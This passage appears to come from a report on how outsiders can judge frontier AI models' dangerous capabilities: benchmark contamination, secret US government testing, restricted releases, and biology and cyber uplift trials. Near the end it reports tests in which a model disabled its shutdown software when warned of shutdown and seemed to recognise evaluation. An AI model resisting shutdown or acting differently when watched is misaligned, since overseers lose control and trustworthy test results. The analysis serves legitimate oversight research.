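They can also show how much contamination there is. Suppose the makers split 400 questions at random, publish 200 and keep 200 private. A model scores 75% on the published half and 62% on the private half. The standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so a gap of 13 points is unlikely to be chance. If the model always gets memorised questions right and solves 62% of the others, the share m that it memorised satisfies

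m + (1 − m) × 0.62 = 0.75

which gives m = 0.34, or about a third of the published questions.

This works only if the people training models can't see the private half. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI paid for the original set and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI agreed not to train on them, but outsiders can't check whether it kept that agreement. Epoch AI held some problems back so that it could test OpenAI's models independently.

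ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, calls one of its sets "semi-private" because testing a commercial model requires sending the puzzles to the developer's servers, where the company could in principle record them. ARC Prize keeps another set fully private for competition entries that run without an internet connection.

Scale AI released DualChem, its held-out chemistry test, in October 2026. The US government's testing centre chose the subject. FedScoop reports that the questions have ambiguous uses; one might concern a process that could make either a useful material or a harmful one. The models tested generally got about half the questions right. They often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

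The public can therefore learn a good deal from a test without seeing its questions, but it has to trust Scale to keep them away from people who train models. Scale also sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. None of this shows that any questions have leaked.

Hiding the questions has drawbacks too. Outsiders can't find mistakes in the answer key, and a developer can still test many versions of a model and report only the best result. Suppose 20 versions would each get 50% on an unlimited supply of questions. On a test of 100 questions, if their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 59% on average, so the published score will be about nine points too high even though no version has seen the questions beforehand.

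### Who gets results that the public doesn't

Developers have the most information about their models and get it first. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies typically use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. During such a period, a developer can have worrying test results for a model that outsiders don't know exists.

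Developers also invite outside evaluators, but usually give them little time and limited access. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release, and SecureBio had eight days with two early versions of GPT-5.5. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators can often only send requests to the model and read its answers. With deeper access, they could examine its internal workings or train it further, which might bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

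A short test is more convincing when it finds a dangerous ability than when it finds none. Suppose a week of testing detects such an ability 60% of the time when the model has it, and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluators initially thought there was a 30% chance that the model had the ability, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.70), or about 15%. So even if a developer let its contractors publish a reassuring finding, readers would need to know how long the contractors had and what they were able to do.

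Contractors also depend on the companies they assess. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that AI companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. An evaluator who wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to soften criticism. A government tester doesn't depend on the developer's money, but it may need the developer's cooperation, and its own superiors can stop it from publishing.

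### The American testing centre stops publishing

The US government's main tester of AI models is a small civilian unit in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its reports can be informative. For example, its assessment of GLM-5.2 gives scores for named models on named tests.

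The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements giving the government early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Even some information about who was taking part in testing has disappeared from a government website. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for testing before release. By 11 May the announcement was gone, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

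On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave intelligence and security agencies a larger role in testing. The following week, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal's account, which Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources, who said CAISI was still evaluating models internally. OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities.

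In November the Associated Press found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone had.

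The British institute, AISI, shows that a government body can get early access to models and still publish a lot. It has reported success rates, computing budgets and costs for named models, including Mythos Preview. It has also been selective. Its first published test results, in May 2024, identified the models only by colours, so readers could see how capable some leading models had become but not which developer needed better safeguards.

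### The framework that nobody outside can read

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is public, but it directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and help choose those partners. Under the order, agencies should share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish a report. The benchmarking process covers only cyber abilities, so even the officials who run it would learn little from it about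 Heron 2's virology abilities.

The White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), it has described the framework only in general terms. Allen's organisation, the nonprofit Protect Democracy, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. The first 132 pages it received were almost entirely blacked out. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), they disclosed little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

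In September the government and Protect Democracy reached an agreement over the documents, but the administration then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter that Protect Democracy received on 30 October. The agencies had found 30 records (60 pages) and withheld all of them in full.

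The government's reasons for secrecy are hard to reconcile. When the lawsuit began, a White House spokesperson defended the lack of detail by saying the government doesn't broadcast everything that is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. In October the government withheld the framework partly under a FOIA exemption that applies only to classified information. Perhaps the spokesperson was talking about other material, or officials classified the text later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claims.

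### Why keep results secret, and why not

There are good reasons for some secrecy. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the order's approach but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. If the threshold were public, a developer might also train its model to score just below it.

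Confidentiality may be necessary for evaluators to get access to models at all. An evaluator with deep access could leak a model's design, or ways around its filters, to competitors and attackers. The executive order therefore promises developers protections against disclosure. Participation is voluntary, so developers who did not trust those protections could refuse to take part, and the government would get no test results from them.

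The main objection is that nobody can check the tester. Hickok points out that researchers, journalists and smaller companies can't know where the threshold is, how the NSA set it, or whether the NSA applies it consistently. For drugs and cars, governments publish at least some of their criteria, and courts and independent experts can eventually review the records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the FOIA case, told Marcus that secrecy also invites corruption, because only a few powerful people know the terms.

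Secret results are also less useful to the people who defend computer systems. A hospital or water company might patch its systems sooner if it knew that the newest models could complete a long network attack. Under the order, trusted partners may get early access to such a model, but Hickok expects many security staff at companies running critical infrastructure will never see the results.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Attackers could use an exploit or a list of test questions, and perhaps a precise threshold. It is much harder to see how they could use rules about who may take part or how a developer can appeal. The withheld framework is only seven pages long. Some of it may be sensitive, but the government claims that it cannot safely separate and release any part.

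### What gets out anyway

Knowing only that a test took place tells outsiders very little, even if the developer then releases the model. The executive order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so a developer could release a model despite a bad result. The order also gives the executive branch no power to choose which products companies can release, though Allen claims it is now doing so. The administration did, however, require Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. So if the government has tested a model and leaves it on sale, that is mild evidence that officials saw nothing alarming.

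The public learned something even from the refusal to release documents. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies for a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and justifies withholding it without revealing its contents. According to Bot Mutiny, the index lists the seven-page framework dated 31 July, a draft executive order, and 28 messages to AI developers. The messages name trusted partners cleared for early access to "a covered model".

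If that description is accurate, the government had treated at least one model as covered. The earliest message is from 25 June, so officials were choosing partners, or preparing to, five weeks before the date on the framework. According to the index, they drew the partners from confidential customer lists. Readers can't tell from the index which models were covered or how many, since 28 messages could concern one model or several.

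A one-line verdict on a named model would be much more useful, especially if there were several. Suppose the government announced only whether each model was covered, and outsiders knew these invented scores on a public cyber benchmark:

| Model | Public cyber score | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | no |
| B | 52% | no |
| C | 60% | yes |
| D | 68% | yes |

If the secret test ranks models in roughly the same order as the public one, its threshold corresponds to a public score between 52% and 60%. Outsiders could then guess that a new model scoring 75% would be covered. If a model scoring 70% were not covered, they could infer that it was unusually weak on the secret test or that the NSA had moved the threshold. But they would first have to know that the developer had submitted the model, because models that are never submitted also have no designation.

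When developers say that a model has reached one of their thresholds, what the public can learn depends heavily on the wording. "We found that the model can do this" reports a positive result, but "we cannot rule it out" may mean only that the tests were too easy or too few to settle the question.

### Does a restricted release reveal a private result?

When a developer offers a model only to selected partners, it may be acting on something it has measured. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic said it did not make Mythos Preview generally available because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws on its own, which would help attackers. Anthropic also published results, and independent exploit tests later supported the claim of a large gain in cyber capability.

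But a developer may also restrict a model for reasons that don't depend on how dangerous it is. A model described as "too dangerous to release" gets a lot of attention. The company may also lack the computing power to serve everyone, want to charge a few large customers a high price, or worry that competitors will train on the model's answers.

The revenue a company loses by restricting a model helps distinguish between the possible reasons for the restriction. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action can be a credible signal if it costs more for someone who is bluffing. Suppose a harmless model would earn $50 million a month on general sale, and the publicity from withholding it is worth $100 million. Withholding it is profitable only if the restriction lasts less than two months. After six months the company has given up $300 million, so publicity alone no longer explains the decision.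 But if the company lacks the computing power to serve more customers, it loses almost no revenue by waiting, and even a long restriction is weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

Developers may also respond differently to similar results. GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as the earlier version of Mythos Preview. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available with safeguards, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners. The later version of Mythos Preview was stronger, but an outsider who knew only how the companies released the models would probably have overestimated the gap between them.

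Restrictions that involve the government are even harder to interpret. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* relays a claim that OpenAI privately agreed to limit its most advanced models to partners chosen by the government. It's unclear from this second-hand claim whether a test result, a general rule or political pressure led to the agreement. If every model above some level goes to trusted partners first, a restriction shows that a model is above that level, but not by how much. The suspension of Anthropic's model could reflect a worrying test result, but the administration was also in a wider dispute with the company.

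Outsiders can therefore learn most from a restriction that is long, expensive, unusual for that developer, and tied to a specific ability. Even then, they learn more about how capable the model is than about how much it improved. A developer may restrict a new model because it improved a lot, or because a small improvement took it just past a threshold.

### Publishing part of the result

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 shows how a contractor can publish results without publishing dangerous instructions. OpenAI turned off its biological filters for the test. The later of the two early versions scored 64.7% on SecureBio's test of worrying human pathogens and refused only 0.1% of the questions, so refusals leave almost no doubt about its score. An ordinary customer, who can't turn off the filters, would find it very hard to get such a clear result.

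Three biologists with PhDs also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. In one case, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a then-unpublished follow-up study. SecureBio concluded that the model's refusals probably limited how much it could help novices, but that the model could still help experienced people find promising lines of research. SecureBio replaced sensitive details in the quoted answers with general descriptions, so readers can follow the reasoning without learning the method.

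According to the report, SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. It also tested early versions over a few days, and OpenAI could have changed the model before release.

Other proposals divide the information between the public and people with permission to see it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers publish a summary of the risk that their internal models will misbehave, and send regulators a confidential annex on the risk that employees might steal or misuse the models. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors in the NSA's process. These centres don't depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, so they would be more independent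 of the companies than of the government. The agencies would also still make the final decisions.

Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model and get little information about it, which might be enough to evaluate a minor update. At the highest, they can examine and retrain the model and read the company's internal results. If a report named the level, readers would know how much weight to give a statement like "we found no evidence of a dangerous capability", even if the rest were redacted.

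Embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company, could see even more. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed his company to accepting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. How much the public learns will depend on the evaluators' contracts. If the company can veto a report, readers will find silence as hard to interpret as they do now. A contract that bars evaluators from publishing details could still let them announce that the company had blocked a report or cut off their access, and either announcement would be a clear warning.

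## Do higher benchmark scores mean more help to a person who wants to do harm?

Suppose an embedded evaluator announced that Heron 2 had scored 54.5% on the virology test, the score predicted from its benchmarks. The public would then know that Heron 2 had scored 4.5 points higher than Heron 1, but not whether anyone who had tried and failed to make a weapon with Heron 1 could succeed with Heron 2.

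### What stands between a score and an act

Someone who wants to cause mass harm with a biological agent has to know what to do and turn that knowledge into a plan. They also need materials, somewhere to work, the manual skill to carry out the plan, and persistence through failures. VCT and similar tests mostly measure knowledge and troubleshooting. A better model therefore makes the difference only for people who already have everything it can't supply.

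Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 novices and 100 trained biologists all want to make a weapon. Among the novices, 97 lack both specialised knowledge and laboratory skill, and three lack only the knowledge. Among the biologists, 40 lack only the knowledge. A model that explained everything perfectly would remove the last obstacle for three novices and 40 biologists, even though the novices would have learnt more from it. But the world has far more novices than biologists, so even a small share of novices could be a lot of people.

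Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps with research, planning and sourcing, while the later steps are physical and require equipment and years of practice. Every step has to succeed, so making one or two easier would not help an unskilled person much.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources. It also quotes Dario Amodei's fear that AI could change this by giving intelligence to malicious people who are otherwise average. Whether AI could do this depends on how much of the missing expertise a chatbot can replace.

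### What the biology tests leave out

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biology tests of eight developers. They concluded that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is hard to interpret. In one part of LAB-Bench, for example, models must find errors that the benchmark's makers planted in published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative because its questions require practical know-how that is hard to find online.

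Developers' trials with people were also hard to interpret. In one trial on acquiring bioweapons, people who had only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set its level of concern at five times that, or 125%, but its system card did not give the maximum score.

Newer tests come somewhat closer to laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI was concerned that benchmarks built around charts from scientific papers miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of everyday work. A model that does well on the new test might tell a user what went wrong in an experiment, but the user would still have to run the next one.

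Sceptics think the tests leave out the hardest part. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley, who carried out an oral history of the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes, argues that the main barrier is tacit knowledge, or know-how that people find hard to put into words. She sees equipment and materials as less of a barrier because anyone can buy them for ordinary purposes. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* likewise argues that people learn laboratory skills from mentors and practice rather than by reading. But the virologists whom Ho and Berg quote see equipment as an obstacle, since a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire secretly.

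Ho and Berg accept both objections in part. They think sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of manual skill, because virologists don't treat it as much more important than other obstacles, and because some tacit knowledge isn't manual. Many people already have access to a laboratory. A robot can also do some of the manual work, as one did when Liu and colleagues had a model write its instructions, although an attacker would need access to a suitable robot.

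Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they couldn't rule it out, so they thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They expected that answering the sceptics would require trials of people using models in a real laboratory.

### Novices at a computer

Two research teams published large trials with novices in early 2026, one on computer tasks and one in a laboratory. Both trials used models from around mid-2025.

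*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on problems from eight benchmarks. Ten participants from fields such as philosophy and English answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without language models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or without them. Everyone could use the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

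Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. At 5% accuracy, a person gets one answer right for every 19 wrong. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, or about three and a half times as many right answers. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27%.

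The effect varied a lot between tests.

| Test | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Work with worrying human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Designing DNA fragments (ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper for the long virology task. They suspect that models didn't help because the novices didn't have to find it themselves. But the team also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to help, which makes the comparison less reliable.

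Novices with models beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On VCT, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. On the fourth test, in molecular biology, the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. The comparison probably overstates how well the novices did relative to the experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time.

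The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. SecureBio's score for o3 on VCT was about 44%, and o3 was one of the models the novices could use. The novices had therefore closed only about 58% of the gap between their internet-only score and o3's. At the same rate, Heron 2's gain of 4.5 points would raise a novice's score by two to three points. This is a very rough estimate, and a novice who learnt to trust a good model might get the whole gain. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

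Safeguards seem to have done little to slow the novices down. About 90% of those with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers gave them goals and unlimited attempts at each task, but no protocols.

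The study randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The study mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. These tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

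| Result | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The trial therefore found no evidence that models helped novices complete the sequence, but models may have helped them grow cells. The difference at this task between people with and without models fell just short of statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among regular attenders (P = 0.025). People with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average.

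Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people would succeed with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with language models, with an interval from 15% to 52%.

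The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial benefit on the full sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. Because only 6.6% of the internet group completed the sequence, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) also overestimated both rates, predicting 12% without models and 27% with them.

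A large benefit in a trial like this would raise the risk of an attack by a smaller factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit.

### Why both trials can be right

Zhang and colleagues counted right answers, while Hong and colleagues counted physical products that passed a test. A model can supply an answer directly, but the novice still has to do the lab work. Models could therefore triple a novice's score on questions and barely change what the same novice can make. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly concludes from the two trials that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

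The computer trial's 4.16 is a ratio of odds and the laboratory trial's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so they can't be compared directly. The two measures can differ widely when success is common. In the cell-growing task, for example, models raised the success rate by a factor of 1.25 but the odds by a factor of 1.79. Expressed as a ratio of accuracies, the computer trial's result is about 3.5. This is still above the top of the laboratory trial's interval, so the difference between the two trials is probably real.

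Novices may also have struggled to use the models well when they had to form their own questions. Every task in the computer trial came with a clear problem, but participants in the laboratory had to notice that something was wrong, work out what to ask and judge the reply. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

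Neither trial tested everything an attacker would need. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask participants to combine them into one project. These choices could make success look easier than it really is. But a determined person could work longer than eight weeks, and would probably be more motivated than a paid volunteer.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

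Some results of the laboratory trial don't fit the obvious explanation that a lack of manual skill stopped the novices. More than half of those without models grew cells, which researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. Far fewer assembled the DNA, even though part of that task is a puzzle that people can solve at a computer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

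*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' chats and notebooks. The analysis focused on the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces and method before doing any lab work. The original trial recorded 56 people with models as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed during the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination that could have worked in their final attempts.

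The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and they had done equally well at the bench, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The true gain would probably be smaller, because people who chose correctly with a poor adviser were perhaps more careful or able than the others. Those who succeeded would also still have had to complete the other core tasks.

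Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A trial with current models could therefore find a larger benefit. But novices can still fail an experiment after getting correct advice, and an analysis of old chats can't show how today's novices would do. The original trial didn't give participants GPT-5 until day 28 or Claude Opus 4.1 until day 35, and it included no later models, so its result is a poor guide to what someone could do with a model released in late 2026.

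Trials can't easily keep up with new models. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, someone who helped run a trial recommends holding one every six months to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. The writer considers a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a trial, a bigger constraint than money.

### What trained people lack

Trained biologists already have many of the skills the novices lacked. They can recognise a bad answer, ask a precise question and do the laboratory work themselves. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI systems have helped researchers in other studies but did little for the novices in theirs. An expert may need only one piece of specialised knowledge or a good idea, which a model might supply. This fits SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, which suggested that the model could help experienced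 people find promising lines of research.

A high score on hard questions may be better evidence that a model can help experts than that it can help beginners. A novice who can't keep cells alive gains nothing from the answer to an obscure virology problem, though the same answer could save a virologist months. A model could also become much more helpful to novices by explaining basic techniques better, without improving on expert-level questions.

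Experts can still get stuck in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with experiments. If experiments are holding up a weapons programme, faster reading and analysis will shorten it only a little.

GovAI's post calls for researchers to start designing trials with experts now, and warns that these trials will be considerably harder to run. An expert's project may take years, and a small improvement in someone's judgement is difficult to measure. Researchers also can't ask participants to make an actual weapon, so they need a harmless task that is hard in the same ways.

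### Why a cyber score is closer to the act

A model can do most of the work of a cyberattack itself. The commands it runs in a test are the kind that would break into a real computer, so a good score is much closer to a harmful act than it is in biology.

| What an attacker needs | Biological weapon | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | the model can supply much of it | the model can supply much of it |
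| Planning | the model can help, but may mislead a novice | the model can plan and revise as it goes |
| Materials | a laboratory and physical supplies | a computer, a connection and money for computing |
| Hands-on skill | the person's own, or partly a robot's | software tools that the model operates |
| Persistence | weeks or months of failed experiments | more attempts, often at a few dollars each |

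Researchers also run uplift trials for cyberattacks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one held for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Its 157 participants attempted challenges such as finding and exploiting software flaws, half with AI tools and half without. The aim was to see how much the tools helped people at different skill levels.

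Trials with people are useful when a person stays in charge. They may be less informative about a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself, because the user's skill then matters much less. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often made the models' answers worse, and a novice hacker who interferes might also make the model's work worse. If the attacker only gives the model a target and waits, the model's own success rate in a realistic test could be a better guide than a trial with people.

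Some cyber tests, such as Irregular's FrontierCyber, use real systems as targets. The equivalent in biology would be a test in which the model had made something in a laboratory, as in the single DNA assembly that Liu and colleagues checked.

But attackers on the internet face obstacles too. They have to get into a network, avoid its defenders and, if they are criminals, turn their access into money. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at long attacks but hardly any better at avoiding detection in short tasks. An attacker could benefit from the whole improvement if the target had no alarms, but might get no further than before if defenders had always caught them.

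Heron 2's five-point gain in coding could therefore be more useful to an attacker than its predicted 4.5-point gain in virology, if better coding also makes it better at hacking. A cyber test would show whether it does. Measuring how much the virology gain would help an attacker would require a laboratory study with human participants.

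## How can the evidence be combined into an estimate?

Nobody will run a laboratory trial for every new release, so an outsider usually has to rely on a general index, one or two tests in the dangerous field, and what can be inferred from the developer's conduct. Each can be wrong by a different amount. The best the outsider can do is combine the evidence into a probability and state the assumptions so that others can check them.

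The question also has to be specific enough to have a probability, such as "Is the new model at least as good at cyberattacks as model X?" rather than "Is the new model dangerous?" Model X should be one with a published evaluation. If the new model is probably at least as good, that evaluation also gives a rough lower bound on what the new model can do.

A good reference is a model that someone other than its developer has tested. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers one such model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, and the two companies agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. The assessment covers only that version, so anyone who uses it to judge a later DeepSeek model still has to estimate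 how much has changed.

### A worked estimate

In this invented example, Heron 3, the successor to Heron 2, has a general index of 160 and no published cyber evaluation. A rival model, Crane, has a full published cyber evaluation and a cyber index of 158. How likely is it that Heron 3 at least matches Crane at cyberattacks?

The general index is also uncertain. Epoch AI reports 90% intervals for it, and dividing half an interval's width by 1.645 gives the standard deviation (the typical size of an error). If Heron 3's interval runs from 155 to 165, the standard deviation is 5 / 1.645, or about 3.

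Heron 3 may also be better or worse at cyberattacks than its general index suggests. Past models are the best guide to the likely size of this difference. If five earlier models had cyber indices that differed from their general ones by +5, −5, +4, −3 and −1, the typical difference is the square root of the average squared difference, or about 4. This figure is rough because it is based on only five models.

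If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(3² + 4²) = 5. The estimate of Heron 3's cyber index is 160, with a standard deviation of 5. Crane's 158 is 0.4 standard deviations below the estimate, and 66% of a bell curve lies above that point.

Then an outsider runs a cyber test that is not saturated, and Heron 3's result corresponds to an index of 164, with a deviation of 4. The standard way to combine the two figures is an average in which each has a weight of one divided by its squared deviation, so that the more precise figure counts for more:

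(160/5² + 164/4²) / (1/5² + 1/4²) = 162.4

The new standard deviation is 1 / √(1/5² + 1/4²) = 3.1. Crane is now 1.4 standard deviations below the estimate, so the chance that Heron 3 at least matches Crane rises to about 92%.

The last three rows of the table show how the result changes with different assumptions.

| Evidence or assumption | Estimate | Deviation | Chance of matching Crane |
|---|---|---|---|
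| General index only | 160 | 5 | 66% |
| General index and cyber test | 162.4 | 3.1 | 92% |
| Past models strayed by 6 points, not 4 | 163.0 | 3.4 | 93% |
| The cyber test has a deviation of 6, not 4 | 161.6 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Crane's own index has a deviation of 2 | 162.4 | 3.1 | 88% |

Once a direct test is available, the estimate depends more on the test's quality than on the exact spread of past models. A range of roughly 80% to 95% would reflect the uncertainty better than 92%. The developer's silence could also change the estimate, but usually by less than one good test would.

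### Allowing for weak tests and safeguards

An outsider's test probably understates what a well-funded attacker could get from Heron 3, and Crane's test may do the same for Crane. If testers gave both models similar tools and budgets, the understatements mostly cancel out in the comparison. If Crane's developer used much better tools, the outsider might raise Heron 3's test result by 3 points and its standard deviation to 5, which would make the chance of a match 94%.

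The wording of a test can also change its result substantially. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled its shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. These tests measured behaviour, but the result of an ability test can also depend on a sentence in the prompt. Fangcun added that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated, which is a reason to give a test a larger deviation.

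The 92% applies only to Heron 3's underlying ability, so the effect of safeguards needs a separate estimate. If anyone can download a model, an outsider should assume that an attacker can use its full ability.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The weighted average works only if the cyber test is new evidence. If an analyst entered the same result twice, the estimate would rise to 163.0, the deviation would fall to 2.5, and the chance of matching Crane would rise from 92% to 98% without any new information.

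Published indices can overlap, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Epoch AI's mathematics and software engineering indices use a subset of the benchmarks in its general index. If an analyst predicts a model's mathematics ability from the general index and then adds the mathematics index as a direct test, they count the mathematics benchmarks twice. The risk is smaller with the Cyber ECI, because the general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks.

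Tests can also overlap without sharing questions. If the errors of two cyber tests each have a standard deviation of 4 and are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 2.8. If the tests use the same software and measure the same narrow skill, their errors might have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation would then be 3.5, so the second test would add little.

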